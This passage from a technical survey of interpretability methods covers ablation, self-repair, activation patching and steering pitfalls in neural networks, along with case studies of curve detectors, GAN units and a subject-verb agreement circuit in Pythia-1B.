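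The 10.3% coverage mentioned earlier is the share of new prompts that at least one such group explained. To count a prompt as explained, the researchers required a divergence of at least 0.7 when they removed the group and at most 0.2 when they kept it. They also required removing the whole set of layers, apart from the "always on" neurons, to do comparable damage, since otherwise keeping the group would prove nothing. For 3.3% of prompts, one group accounted for the contribution of twelve or more layers.

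Random groups also pass sometimes, partly because there are so many groups and combinations of layers to try. In a smaller run, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each neuron in its layer. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups in the same run. The real groups clearly covered more, but a single pass is weaker evidence than one would expect from the thresholds.

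The low coverage doesn't show that the remaining prompts depend on large groups. The search could miss a group because its behaviour was rare in the data, because the initial estimates were poor, or because some of its neurons act at earlier tokens. The method also assigned each neuron to only one group at each setting of the search, although a neuron may take part in several.

### When later components make up the loss

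The "an" neurons can replace one another because they contribute to the same result. Removing a unit can also cause later components to compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers can compensate for a removed attention layer in a language model with seven billion parameters. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each attention layer's direct effect by applying the unembedding to the layer's output and recording how much it raised the logit of the model's top answer. For most layers, removal lowered that logit by less than the direct effect, although the expected drop was at least as large because removal might also damage later layers.

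A later attention layer sometimes compensated by increasing its own contribution. Later blocks of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off components during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

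Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the compensation exceeded the loss, so the right answer became more likely after the head was removed. Because self-repair is usually incomplete, the researchers think ablation can still identify the most important heads, though it may misjudge borderline ones.

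Part of the effect comes from the rescaling step through which entropy neurons act. Removing a head usually makes the running total smaller, so the model divides it by less and the other components' contributions end up larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. Without the head, the logit would be 9.5 if the divisor stayed the same. If the divisor falls by 2%, the logit is instead 9.5/0.98 = 9.69, a recovery of 0.19 even though no other component has changed its output.

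Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The rescaling also depends on the method of removal. On the tokens where one head mattered most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Other apparent repairs come from components that were already offsetting the removed one's effect. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7. The head's direct effect is 10, but removing it also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 3. The formula counts the other 7 as self-repair, even though no component has taken over the head's function.

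Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is a release of opposition that already exists in the intact model. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the core's activation on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

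$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

For a unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the contribution is −2 in the intact model, 1 at the halfway point and 4 when the core has the opposite value. If an experimenter compared only the intact and altered models, the unit would seem to start compensating for the alteration. But the three values lie on a straight line, which suggests that the unit follows the same rule throughout.

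Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well. If this account is right, then zero, mean and resample ablation each move a component by a different, uncontrolled amount on each prompt, which would help explain why self-repair looks so noisy.

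Independent evidence shows that such opposition is common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and as they reduced the contribution, the opposition weakened at a nearly steady rate.

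Ahmad and colleagues tested only true-or-false judgments, read from a single token, so their rule may not cover every kind of self-repair. Their account still affects how we should interpret a small ablation effect. If removing a head shows an effect only 30% as large as the head's contribution, that is a fair measure of its net effect in the intact model when a neuron always cancels the other 70%, but it understates what the head was doing when a backup starts working only after the removal.

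### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers usually report the average effect of removing a unit over a dataset. Suppose removing a unit lowers the right answer's logit by 3 on a quarter of the prompts and raises it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is zero, even though the removal changes the logit on every prompt. An average can also hide an effect confined to a few cases, as with the bed unit.

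*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes another such case, in which an SAE feature seemed important on average for sentences about Mary and John. The feature was involved only when the opening clause named the giver first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The same note describes a steering direction for a model's stated belief in gun rights. Its effect increased smoothly on average, but it had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of examples.

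KL divergence is never negative, so opposite effects can't cancel, but it doesn't show whether a removal helped or hurt. A median can also hide a minority of prompts that respond differently. Among the "an" prompts, removing the six neurons had almost no effect on some common expressions, such as "to give you an", which the model still completed with "example". Plotting the effect on each prompt would reveal these patterns. The note on averages recommends at least reporting the variance, but warns that a search through many subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance.

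### A large effect doesn't identify the function

Removing L23:6134 stops the copying group from working, but this doesn't show that the neuron copies anything. It might carry the name "Delta", signal that a name from earlier in the text should come next, or keep another neuron within its working range. Any of these roles would make it critical. Patching could help distinguish between them. If the neuron carries the name, replacing its value with the one it takes in a passage about a different file should push the model towards that file's name.

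The damage from removing a component may not depend on what the component computes. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on whole blocks of image classifiers. Mean ablation changes a block's output by a list of numbers. For comparison, they added the same numbers to the output in a shuffled order, which disturbs the network by the same amount in the same place but is unrelated to what the block computed.

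In the smallest version of MambaVision, removing a block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change reduced it by almost exactly as much. Ranking the blocks by damage would therefore mostly have shown where the network is sensitive to disturbance. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real removals reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the comparison can detect a block whose content matters. Removing all blocks of one type together in MambaVision did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals, far more than shuffled changes did, so content mattered there too.

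The words that a unit promotes don't establish its effect on the model's verdict either. Ahmad and colleagues chose their later units because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Many of these units had no effect on the verdict in the intact model, and others pushed against the correct verdict.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that causal dependence isn't transitive, so we can't always join separate findings into a chain. Suppose that removing unit A lowers unit B from 8 to 7, and that the output changes only if B falls below 5. Then B depends on A and the output depends on B, but removing A doesn't change the output.

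Researchers can test an idea about what a unit contributes by predicting what would make the unit unnecessary. Sun and colleagues suspected that the massive activations in language models supply a constant bias to attention, which the standard design doesn't provide. When they trained a version of GPT-2 with explicit bias terms in its attention layers, it performed as well as the standard version but did not develop massive activations. This result supports a specific account of what the activations do, while zeroing them had shown only that models depend on them.

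## What happens when inputs or activations leave the studied range?

Researchers test a unit on particular inputs and with particular interventions, but they usually want conclusions that hold more widely. Two separate problems can make those conclusions wrong. The unit may behave differently on inputs unlike those tested. An intervention may also create an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no ordinary input produces, so the result may not reflect how the network normally works. Testing more varied inputs helps with the first problem but not the second.

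### Features that keep firing but lose their effect

A unit's strongest examples can change with the dataset, as happened with BERT's neuron 221. A unit's effect on the output can also change, even when its firing hardly does. *From Correlation to Cause* tested this with its ten GPT-2 name features by rewording prompt endings like "John gave a drink to" into ones like "it was John who handed a drink to". The task stayed the same, and the model still solved it.

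| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation of each feature on its own name | 28 to 52 | 27 to 44 |
| Average loss of preference when a feature is removed | 0.89 logits | 0.42 logits |
| Loss for the "Mary" feature | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Loss for the "Adam" feature | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Loss for the "Sid" feature | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 14%, which is too little to explain why the features' effects halved. The attention head that contributes most to this task also mattered almost as much as before. The features could therefore still reliably detect a name, but removing them would often suppress it less than expected.

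This is a single experiment with one new sentence pattern and a small model. The autoencoder had only 1,024 features and was trained on 2,000 prompts with the original wording. It may describe the activations for the new wording less well, in which case part of the decline comes from the autoencoder and not from GPT-2.

Larger studies provide less direct evidence. Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effects vary between contexts, and they cite earlier work in which rephrasing a prompt sometimes reversed the effect of steering. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a score for features whose activations repeatedly shift in the same direction when prompts vary in related ways. We would need a similar before-and-after comparison in a larger model to learn how common the GPT-2 result is.

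### States that no input produces

In the husky network, even simple interventions create unnatural states. Setting $u_4$ to zero gives it a value that it never normally has. Patching $u_2$ also creates an unnatural state, even though 0 and 1 are both ordinary values for that unit, because $u_2$ and $u_3$ are equal on every picture and so no picture makes $u_2$ 1 and $u_3$ 0. We still reached the right conclusion about $u_2$ because the network adds the two units, which gives a sensible result even for this unusual combination. We can't count on a larger network to handle unusual combinations as well.

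Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that the problem is very general. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Swapping single neurons' values is certain to produce a natural state only if every combination of their natural values also occurs naturally. Among convex shapes, only a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes (or its equivalent in more dimensions) has this property.

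They also measured the problem in Llama models with three common methods: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned part of the state. For each method, they calculated how far the points in a set of altered activations would have to move to match a set of natural ones. This distance was always larger than the distance between sets of natural activations.

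Strong steering can push activations even further outside the studied range. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the added vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. If the vector has the same length as the activation and is at right angles to it, the result is 41% longer than the original and points 45 degrees away from it. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the running total at a given layer has nearly the same length for all inputs, so such a length would be unusual.

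Restoring the original length doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes a test in which moving the activation in other directions made the model's behaviour worse, even though the activation's length and the strength of the steered concept stayed fixed. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line between concepts with steering along a curve fitted to natural activations, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" If a model arranges the days around a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where there are no days. Steering along the curve produced more natural outputs.

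An unnatural state need not lead to a wrong conclusion. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later layers, for example because they multiply it by zero. They call a change pernicious if it makes the network produce the expected answer in a way the network never normally would. Their example is a small network with four natural inputs, two from class A and two from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network classify both B inputs as A, as intended. But for one of them, the new classification comes entirely from a unit that is zero on all four natural inputs.

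### A patch through a silent neuron

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can mislead in this way even when both inputs are ordinary. Instead of a whole neuron, they patched a direction $v$ of length 1, which may combine several neurons. To patch from input A into input B, we change B's state as follows:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

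Two neurons are enough to show the problem. The first is 1 or −1, depending on the input, but has an outgoing weight of 0. The second is always 0, but the output equals its activation. Neither neuron passes on any information about the input: the first is disconnected from the output, and the second never varies. Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) has these effects:

| What we patch | New state | Output |
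|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the first neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| the diagonal (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |

The two inputs differ along the first diagonal because of the first neuron. The patch adds (1, 1) to the state, which activates the second neuron even though no input does. An experimenter who saw only the change in output might conclude that the diagonal carries the network's information about the input.

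In a fuller version of the example, a third neuron carries the real signal. The state is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. If we patch along the diagonal of the first two neurons from $x = 1$ into $x = -1$, the state becomes $(0, 1, -1)$ and the output becomes $2 - 1 = 1$. Patching the third neuron instead gives the same output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that changes the model's answer as intended when patched. Patching the learned direction in one block of neurons reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%.

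Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. A block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 entries of the running total, so the neurons' activations can vary along at least three quarters of their dimensions without changing the block's output. Activity along those dimensions can still correlate with the input, and a search can combine them with a direction that affects the output but is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether. They found a direction in the running total itself that also passed further tests of its effect on the answer.

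### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. They see the directions as part of how a network represents information, and think a good method should find them.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object to a test that Makelov and colleagues used. The test splits a direction into a part that the outgoing weights cancel and a part that they don't, then patches along the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, this is taken to mean that the direction relied on the cancelled part. Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third neuron in the example, which does carry the signal. The part that remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation it keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject this neuron.

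But this result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. If we rescale it to (0, 0.89, 0.45), patching from $x = 1$ into $x = -1$ adds (0, 0.8, 0.4) to the state and 2 to the output, which is the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the mismatch, though Wu and colleagues expected it to make the mismatch larger. The misleading diagonal then passes the test too, because its remaining part points in the same direction. There is only one such direction because the network has only one output, so we can't tell from this small network whether the test works.

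Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The GPT-2 direction removed 46.7% of the preference but changed the answer as intended in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the running total. A large percentage can reflect a tiny change. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything relevant, which is fair if the claim is that the direction controls the answer. But many real components shift a preference without reversing it, so a researcher who measured logits could still have mistaken this direction for one of them.

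Makelov and colleagues also reported misleading directions for stored facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. They trained each of these directions on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may not work for any other fact, so it shouldn't count as an explanation, regardless of how it works.

The remaining disagreement is about what a patch is supposed to establish. The diagonal is a correct discovery if the claim is only that changing a direction can change the output, but a false positive if the claim is that the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs.

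### Planting silent pathways on purpose

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often a search finds the wrong mechanism when one is available. They added pathways to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to check whether a successful patch had depended on them.

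One task was to follow "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she". When DAS was trained on models with pathways that pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task came mainly through those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 and 17% to 76% in the larger models. The optimizer finds whichever route is easiest, which may not be the one the model normally uses.

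Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reveal the false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because patches that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than patches that worked normally. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway may let a small shift in the activation change the decision. Distances like those Grant and colleagues measured are therefore a reason for caution, but they don't identify which results are wrong.

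For a more useful check, Liu and Chen reran each patch while holding every later neuron they tracked within its range on natural inputs with the same answer. Most of the effect disappeared if the decision depended on neurons outside that range. In *unmodified* models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this check. The exceptions to this low rate came from searches in Qwen2.5-7B that were not allowed to use the most obvious directions. In one such setting, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons.

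So far, the false positives that Makelov and colleagues warned about seem possible but rare in ordinary use. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of false successes when a planted pathway kept each neuron within its range and only the combination was unnatural, compared with 80% to 94% when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range. The state with $u_2 = 1$ and $u_3 = 0$ is also an unnatural combination of values that are each within range.

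Changing the search can also help. Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers to the search. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell much less, from 94–98% to 87–89%.

### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a simpler warning sign. Intervening along a learned direction often changes the output more than replacing the whole state does. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS's typical score is two to three times that of patching the whole state. Researchers have taken such scores as evidence that DAS isolates a concept especially well.

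The two-neuron example suggests another explanation. Patching one diagonal changes the output by 1, patching the other changes it by −1, and patching both neurons changes it by 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when the changes are small enough for a linear approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

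In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies a film review as positive or negative. Replacing the model's last internal state before the output has the same effect as replacing the review. Replacing only the part of that state along a single learned direction had three times the effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method used to learn the direction, normally trains it to make the intended answer as likely as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They repeated this result in fourteen models.

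One recommendation is to always report the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of patching a learned part. In GPT-2, comparing 46.7% with −8% would have shown that something was wrong. Replacing a whole layer at every word also guarantees that the resulting state is natural, because the second input produces that state.

### An audit of steering in 17 models

Even when steering works, comparing its strength between models is difficult. Wu, Zhao and Chen (*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, 2026) audited several claims about concepts in language models, using 17 models from five families with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their steering direction for Paris, for example, was the difference between a model's average activations on sentences about Paris and on neutral sentences.

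With a common, uncorrected procedure, steering seemed to become steadily more effective from the smallest Qwen3 model to the one with 14 billion parameters. But the procedure used the same multiplier for every model. The length of the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the running total, with no clear relation to model size, so the models were not receiving comparable doses. A better procedure sets the dose as a fraction $c$ of that length:

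$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

Here $h$ is the running total and $d$ is the steering direction. The audit combined this with three other controls:

| Control | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Choose neurons, layers and strengths on some examples and test them on others | Mistaking lucky choices for real effects |
| Scale the direction to the running total's length | Giving models different doses |
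| Check that the direction favours its own concept over a similar one, that the similar concept's direction does the opposite, and that random directions do neither | Counting any disturbance as steering |
| Compare with shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report confidence intervals | Mistaking noise for an effect |

With these controls, steering still worked at every size, but its growth with size was no longer significant. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so moderate growth remains possible. Wu, Zhao and Chen attribute the original trend to a combination of raw units, a crude measure of the output, and a fixed layer and strength, and report that correcting any one of these removes the trend. This conclusion rests on further nonsignificant results, some with very wide intervals, so we can't tell how much each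 choice contributed.

The effect of steering rose with strength, peaked and then fell. When asked for a short everyday story, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a woman drinking her morning coffee. Steering with the Paris direction at a strength of 0.2 gave her a view of the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

Single neurons did worse than directions. Wu, Zhao and Chen measured selectivity as $d'$, the gap between a neuron's average activations with and without a concept, divided by the activations' typical spread. In one representative model, the best neurons scored about 6 on the examples used to choose them but only about 2 on new examples. Some scored lower than neurons chosen for made-up concepts. When the best neuron is picked from many thousands, part of its score is always due to luck.

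Fixing the activation of the most selective neurons at a chosen value made the model's text worse without introducing the concept. Forcing these neurons in this way is therefore not sufficient to produce the concept. They may still contribute to it at ordinary activations, because the forced value may itself have created an unnatural state.

The choice of ranking method could also change the apparent function of a group of neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English and set their activations to zero. When they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They repeated the test in nine models, ranking neurons by how much more they fired for one language than the other. Removing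 a language's neurons then hurt that language significantly more in seven of the nine models, for both Chinese and English. They describe the asymmetry as flipping, but by this count it disappeared. Because zero may be an unnatural value for these neurons, they suggest repeating the test with the neurons set to their average activations.

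## Has the function of any unit been established?

One of the strongest cases concerns ten neurons in an early layer of Inception V1 that respond to curves. They respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiments behind the first four.

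### Seven arguments about curves

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the algorithm for making different kinds of picture. Olah and colleagues count this as causal evidence, because the algorithm adds something to the picture only if it raises the activation. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 show clocks, so someone who saw only those, and not the visualizations, might have called it a clock detector. But the fooling circuits showed that a visualization can be unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs, so the claim also needs support from real images.

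The second argument uses dataset examples. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images without a curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the patches that strongly activated neuron 379 were reliably curves.

Strong activations are rare, however. The neuron fires on 11% of patches, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activate it weakly had no obvious curve. To weigh the rare strong activations against the common weak ones, the researchers estimated how much of the neuron's total activation came from each group $g$:

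$$\text{share}_g = \frac{\sum_{x \in g} a(x)}{\sum_{x} a(x)}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 90 patches without a curve and 30 on 10 patches with one. Curves then account for 10% of its firings but 300/390, or 77%, of its activation. For neuron 379, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the activation. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors. When they traced activations back to the previous layer, they found that many of the patches labelled as having no curve contained a faint one. This explanation is plausible, but they knew these patches had activated the neuron when they looked for faint curves in them. They also did not report how many curves the neuron misses, because labelling errors would have dominated that figure.

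Drawing curves from scratch avoids the labelling problem, since the experimenter sets the angle, radius and colour. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. To test whether the neurons respond to anything with the right slope, the researchers drew corners and gradually rounded them. A sharp corner activated a neuron weakly when one side lined up with the neuron's preferred curve, and the activation grew as the corner became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

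The fourth argument, joint tuning, concerns the neurons as a family. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one neuron, its activation faded and the neuron for the next angle began to fire. This suggests that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. The family had gaps at some angles, which the researchers partly explained by other neurons that respond to curves at two angles. Gorton (2024) later trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found more curve detectors that fill gaps in the original family.

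All four arguments depend on a sample of images, whereas a neuron's weights apply to every image. The curve detectors receive most of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The weights from a simpler detector with the same orientation form a small grid that is positive along an arc and negative or near zero around it. The weights from simpler detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the arc. The neuron therefore adds up evidence that each point of the arc slopes the right way. This fifth argument would rule out other triggers if it covered all the weights, but Olah and colleagues don't understand many of the smaller ones.

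Only the sixth argument concerns what the neurons' firing does. The curve detectors' outgoing weights connect them to neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and those neurons use the curve detectors as one would expect. This is evidence about the next step of the computation, but it doesn't measure how much the network's final output depends on the curve detectors.

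The last argument comes from a replacement circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set its weights by hand, using their account of how the original neurons work instead of copying the trained weights. On drawn curves, the hand-set neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and angles. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, so a vague idea of curve detection would hardly have been enough to build it. However, it handles colours and textures less well than the original, and drawn curves are the easiest images on which to match the original.

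Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these neurons to fire and that any other triggers must be rare or weak. The evidence supports this well because the seven arguments have different weaknesses. For example, a flaw that made a visualization misleading would not also produce an arc in the weights.

### Units that add trees and doors

In an image generator, researchers can see a unit's effect in the picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. Each GAN produced one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. Each unit was a channel, whose activations form a coarse map of the picture.

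The researchers first looked for correlates of each unit's activity. A separate network marked the area of each object in 1,000 generated pictures, and they compared these areas with the areas where each unit was most active. For one unit in a dining-room GAN, the overlap between its most active areas and the areas labelled "table" was 34% of the total area they covered together. The tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint.

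As Bau and colleagues point out, such a unit might still not cause the tables. They therefore set units to zero or to a fixed high value, and measured the average causal effect on an object:

$$\delta = \frac{E[s(x_{\text{on}})] - E[s(x_{\text{off}})]}{E[s(x)]}$$

$s$ is the share of the picture that the object covers, and $E$ is the average over many pictures. If trees cover 10% of a picture normally, 4% with the units off and 16% with them on, the effect is (0.16 − 0.04)/0.10 = 1.2. Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers searched for the set of units with the largest effect. In the church GAN, trees shrank or disappeared as the researchers turned off more of the tree units, while the buildings remained.

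In the conference-room GAN, Bau and colleagues erased most of the people, curtains or windows by removing 20 of a layer's 512 units, depending on which 20 they removed. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that a GAN learns to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the scene. Alternatively, 20 units may have been too few. One layer of the dining-room GAN had 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables, and one layer of the living-room GAN had 65 that matched sofas, so other units that could produce the same objects may have remained.

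Adding objects worked only in some places. The researchers chose 20 door units in the church GAN and set them to their average value for doors at a single point. On a building, especially where there were already windows or bricks, this produced a door that matched the building in size, material and style. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced no door. The effect of these units therefore depends on their surroundings, so "door units" is an incomplete description. Bau and colleagues don't know how later layers suppress the door. Active door units in the middle of the sky may also be an off-distribution state, in which case the failure is weak evidence about how the GAN normally keeps doors out of the sky.

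Their best-controlled result concerns visual defects. By looking at each unit's ten strongest pictures, a person could find 20 units associated with defects in about ten minutes. The researchers then removed these units and measured how far the statistics of the generated pictures were from those of real photographs, where lower is better:

| Units removed | Distance from real photographs | People who found the result more realistic than the original |
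|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |
| The 20 "defect" units | 27.14 | 72.4% |

Here, removing 20 units chosen by their top-activating examples had a large effect, and removing 20 random units didn't produce the same improvement. But the figures are for the whole set, so we can't tell from them what each unit does.

### Eighteen neurons for "is" and "are"

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what their firing changes. They studied how the language model Pythia-1B chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The circuit they describe has ten neurons that act at the subject, an attention head that carries information from there to the last word, and eight neurons that act at the last word and push the model towards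 or away from a verb form.

To find out what the ten subject neurons respond to, they ran the model on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 words that aren't nouns. All ten neurons were close to zero on singular nouns and other words, and averaged between 1.0 and 3.6 on plurals. The model therefore seems to signal plurals with these neurons and treat the singular as the default. These are typical neurons from the circuit:

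| Neuron | Acts at | Average activation, singular subject | Average activation, plural subject | Pushes towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5:3793 | the subject | −0.10 | 3.31 | – |
| L14:1160 | the last word | −0.06 | 2.88 | "are", "were", "have" |
| L14:4146 | the last word | 1.67 | −0.05 | "is", "was", "has" |
| L15:2511 | the last word | −0.05 | 1.36 | the wrong verb |

L15:2511 is one of five neurons that weaken the model's preference for the right verb. Setting any one of them to its average activation strengthened that preference by 3% to 7%, and setting all five to their averages strengthened it by 25%.

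To test the circuit as a whole, Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of how many times likelier the right verb is than the wrong one. In the intact model it was 3.48, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as likely. They then calculated

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

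$G_{\text{average}}$ is the gap when the circuit's activations are set to their averages. $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is the gap when they are set to their values from the same sentence with the other form of the noun. $G_{\text{other}}$ is the gap when the model reads that other sentence, still counting the original verb as right. With averages, the gap fell to 0.76, so necessity was 78%. With swapped values, it fell to −2.29, which made the wrong verb about ten times as likely as the right one. Since $G_{\text{other}}$ was −3.48, sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

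For comparison, intervening on the head and *all* the neurons at the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, gave 83% and 88%. Swapping all of those neurons except the 18 left the gap almost unchanged, at 3.54. Arora and colleagues had needed about 200 neurons for the same kind of task in a larger model, but their circuit came closer to a perfect score.

The attention head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. Using distributed alignment search, Yao and colleagues found a single direction, out of the 256 dimensions in the head's output, that scored about 71% on both. They reported a slightly negative effect for the other 255 dimensions. A misleading direction would score well above the whole head, but this one scored only slightly higher.

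The circuit also worked on sentences that the researchers had not used to find it. Sufficiency was 80% to 89% with a relative clause between subject and verb, 82% on sentences from Wikipedia, 82% with new nouns and 85% with new verbs. But it fell to 42% when they added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suspect that the last eight neurons work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. If so, a label like "makes verbs agree" would be too broad for those neurons.

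The researchers also can't say how the model first detects that a noun is plural. They left the first layer's neurons out of the circuit because removing those neurons damages the model's predictions in general. The main scores are for the whole circuit, so they don't show how much any one plural neuron contributes.

### The same behaviour from different neurons

Yao and colleagues also examined saved copies of the model from different stages of training. After 512 steps it still always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000 of 143,000 it was right about both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, slightly better than the 94.8% it reached at the end. The components behind this behaviour kept changing:

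| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Score of head 7, layer 15 | Score of head 7, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 12% |
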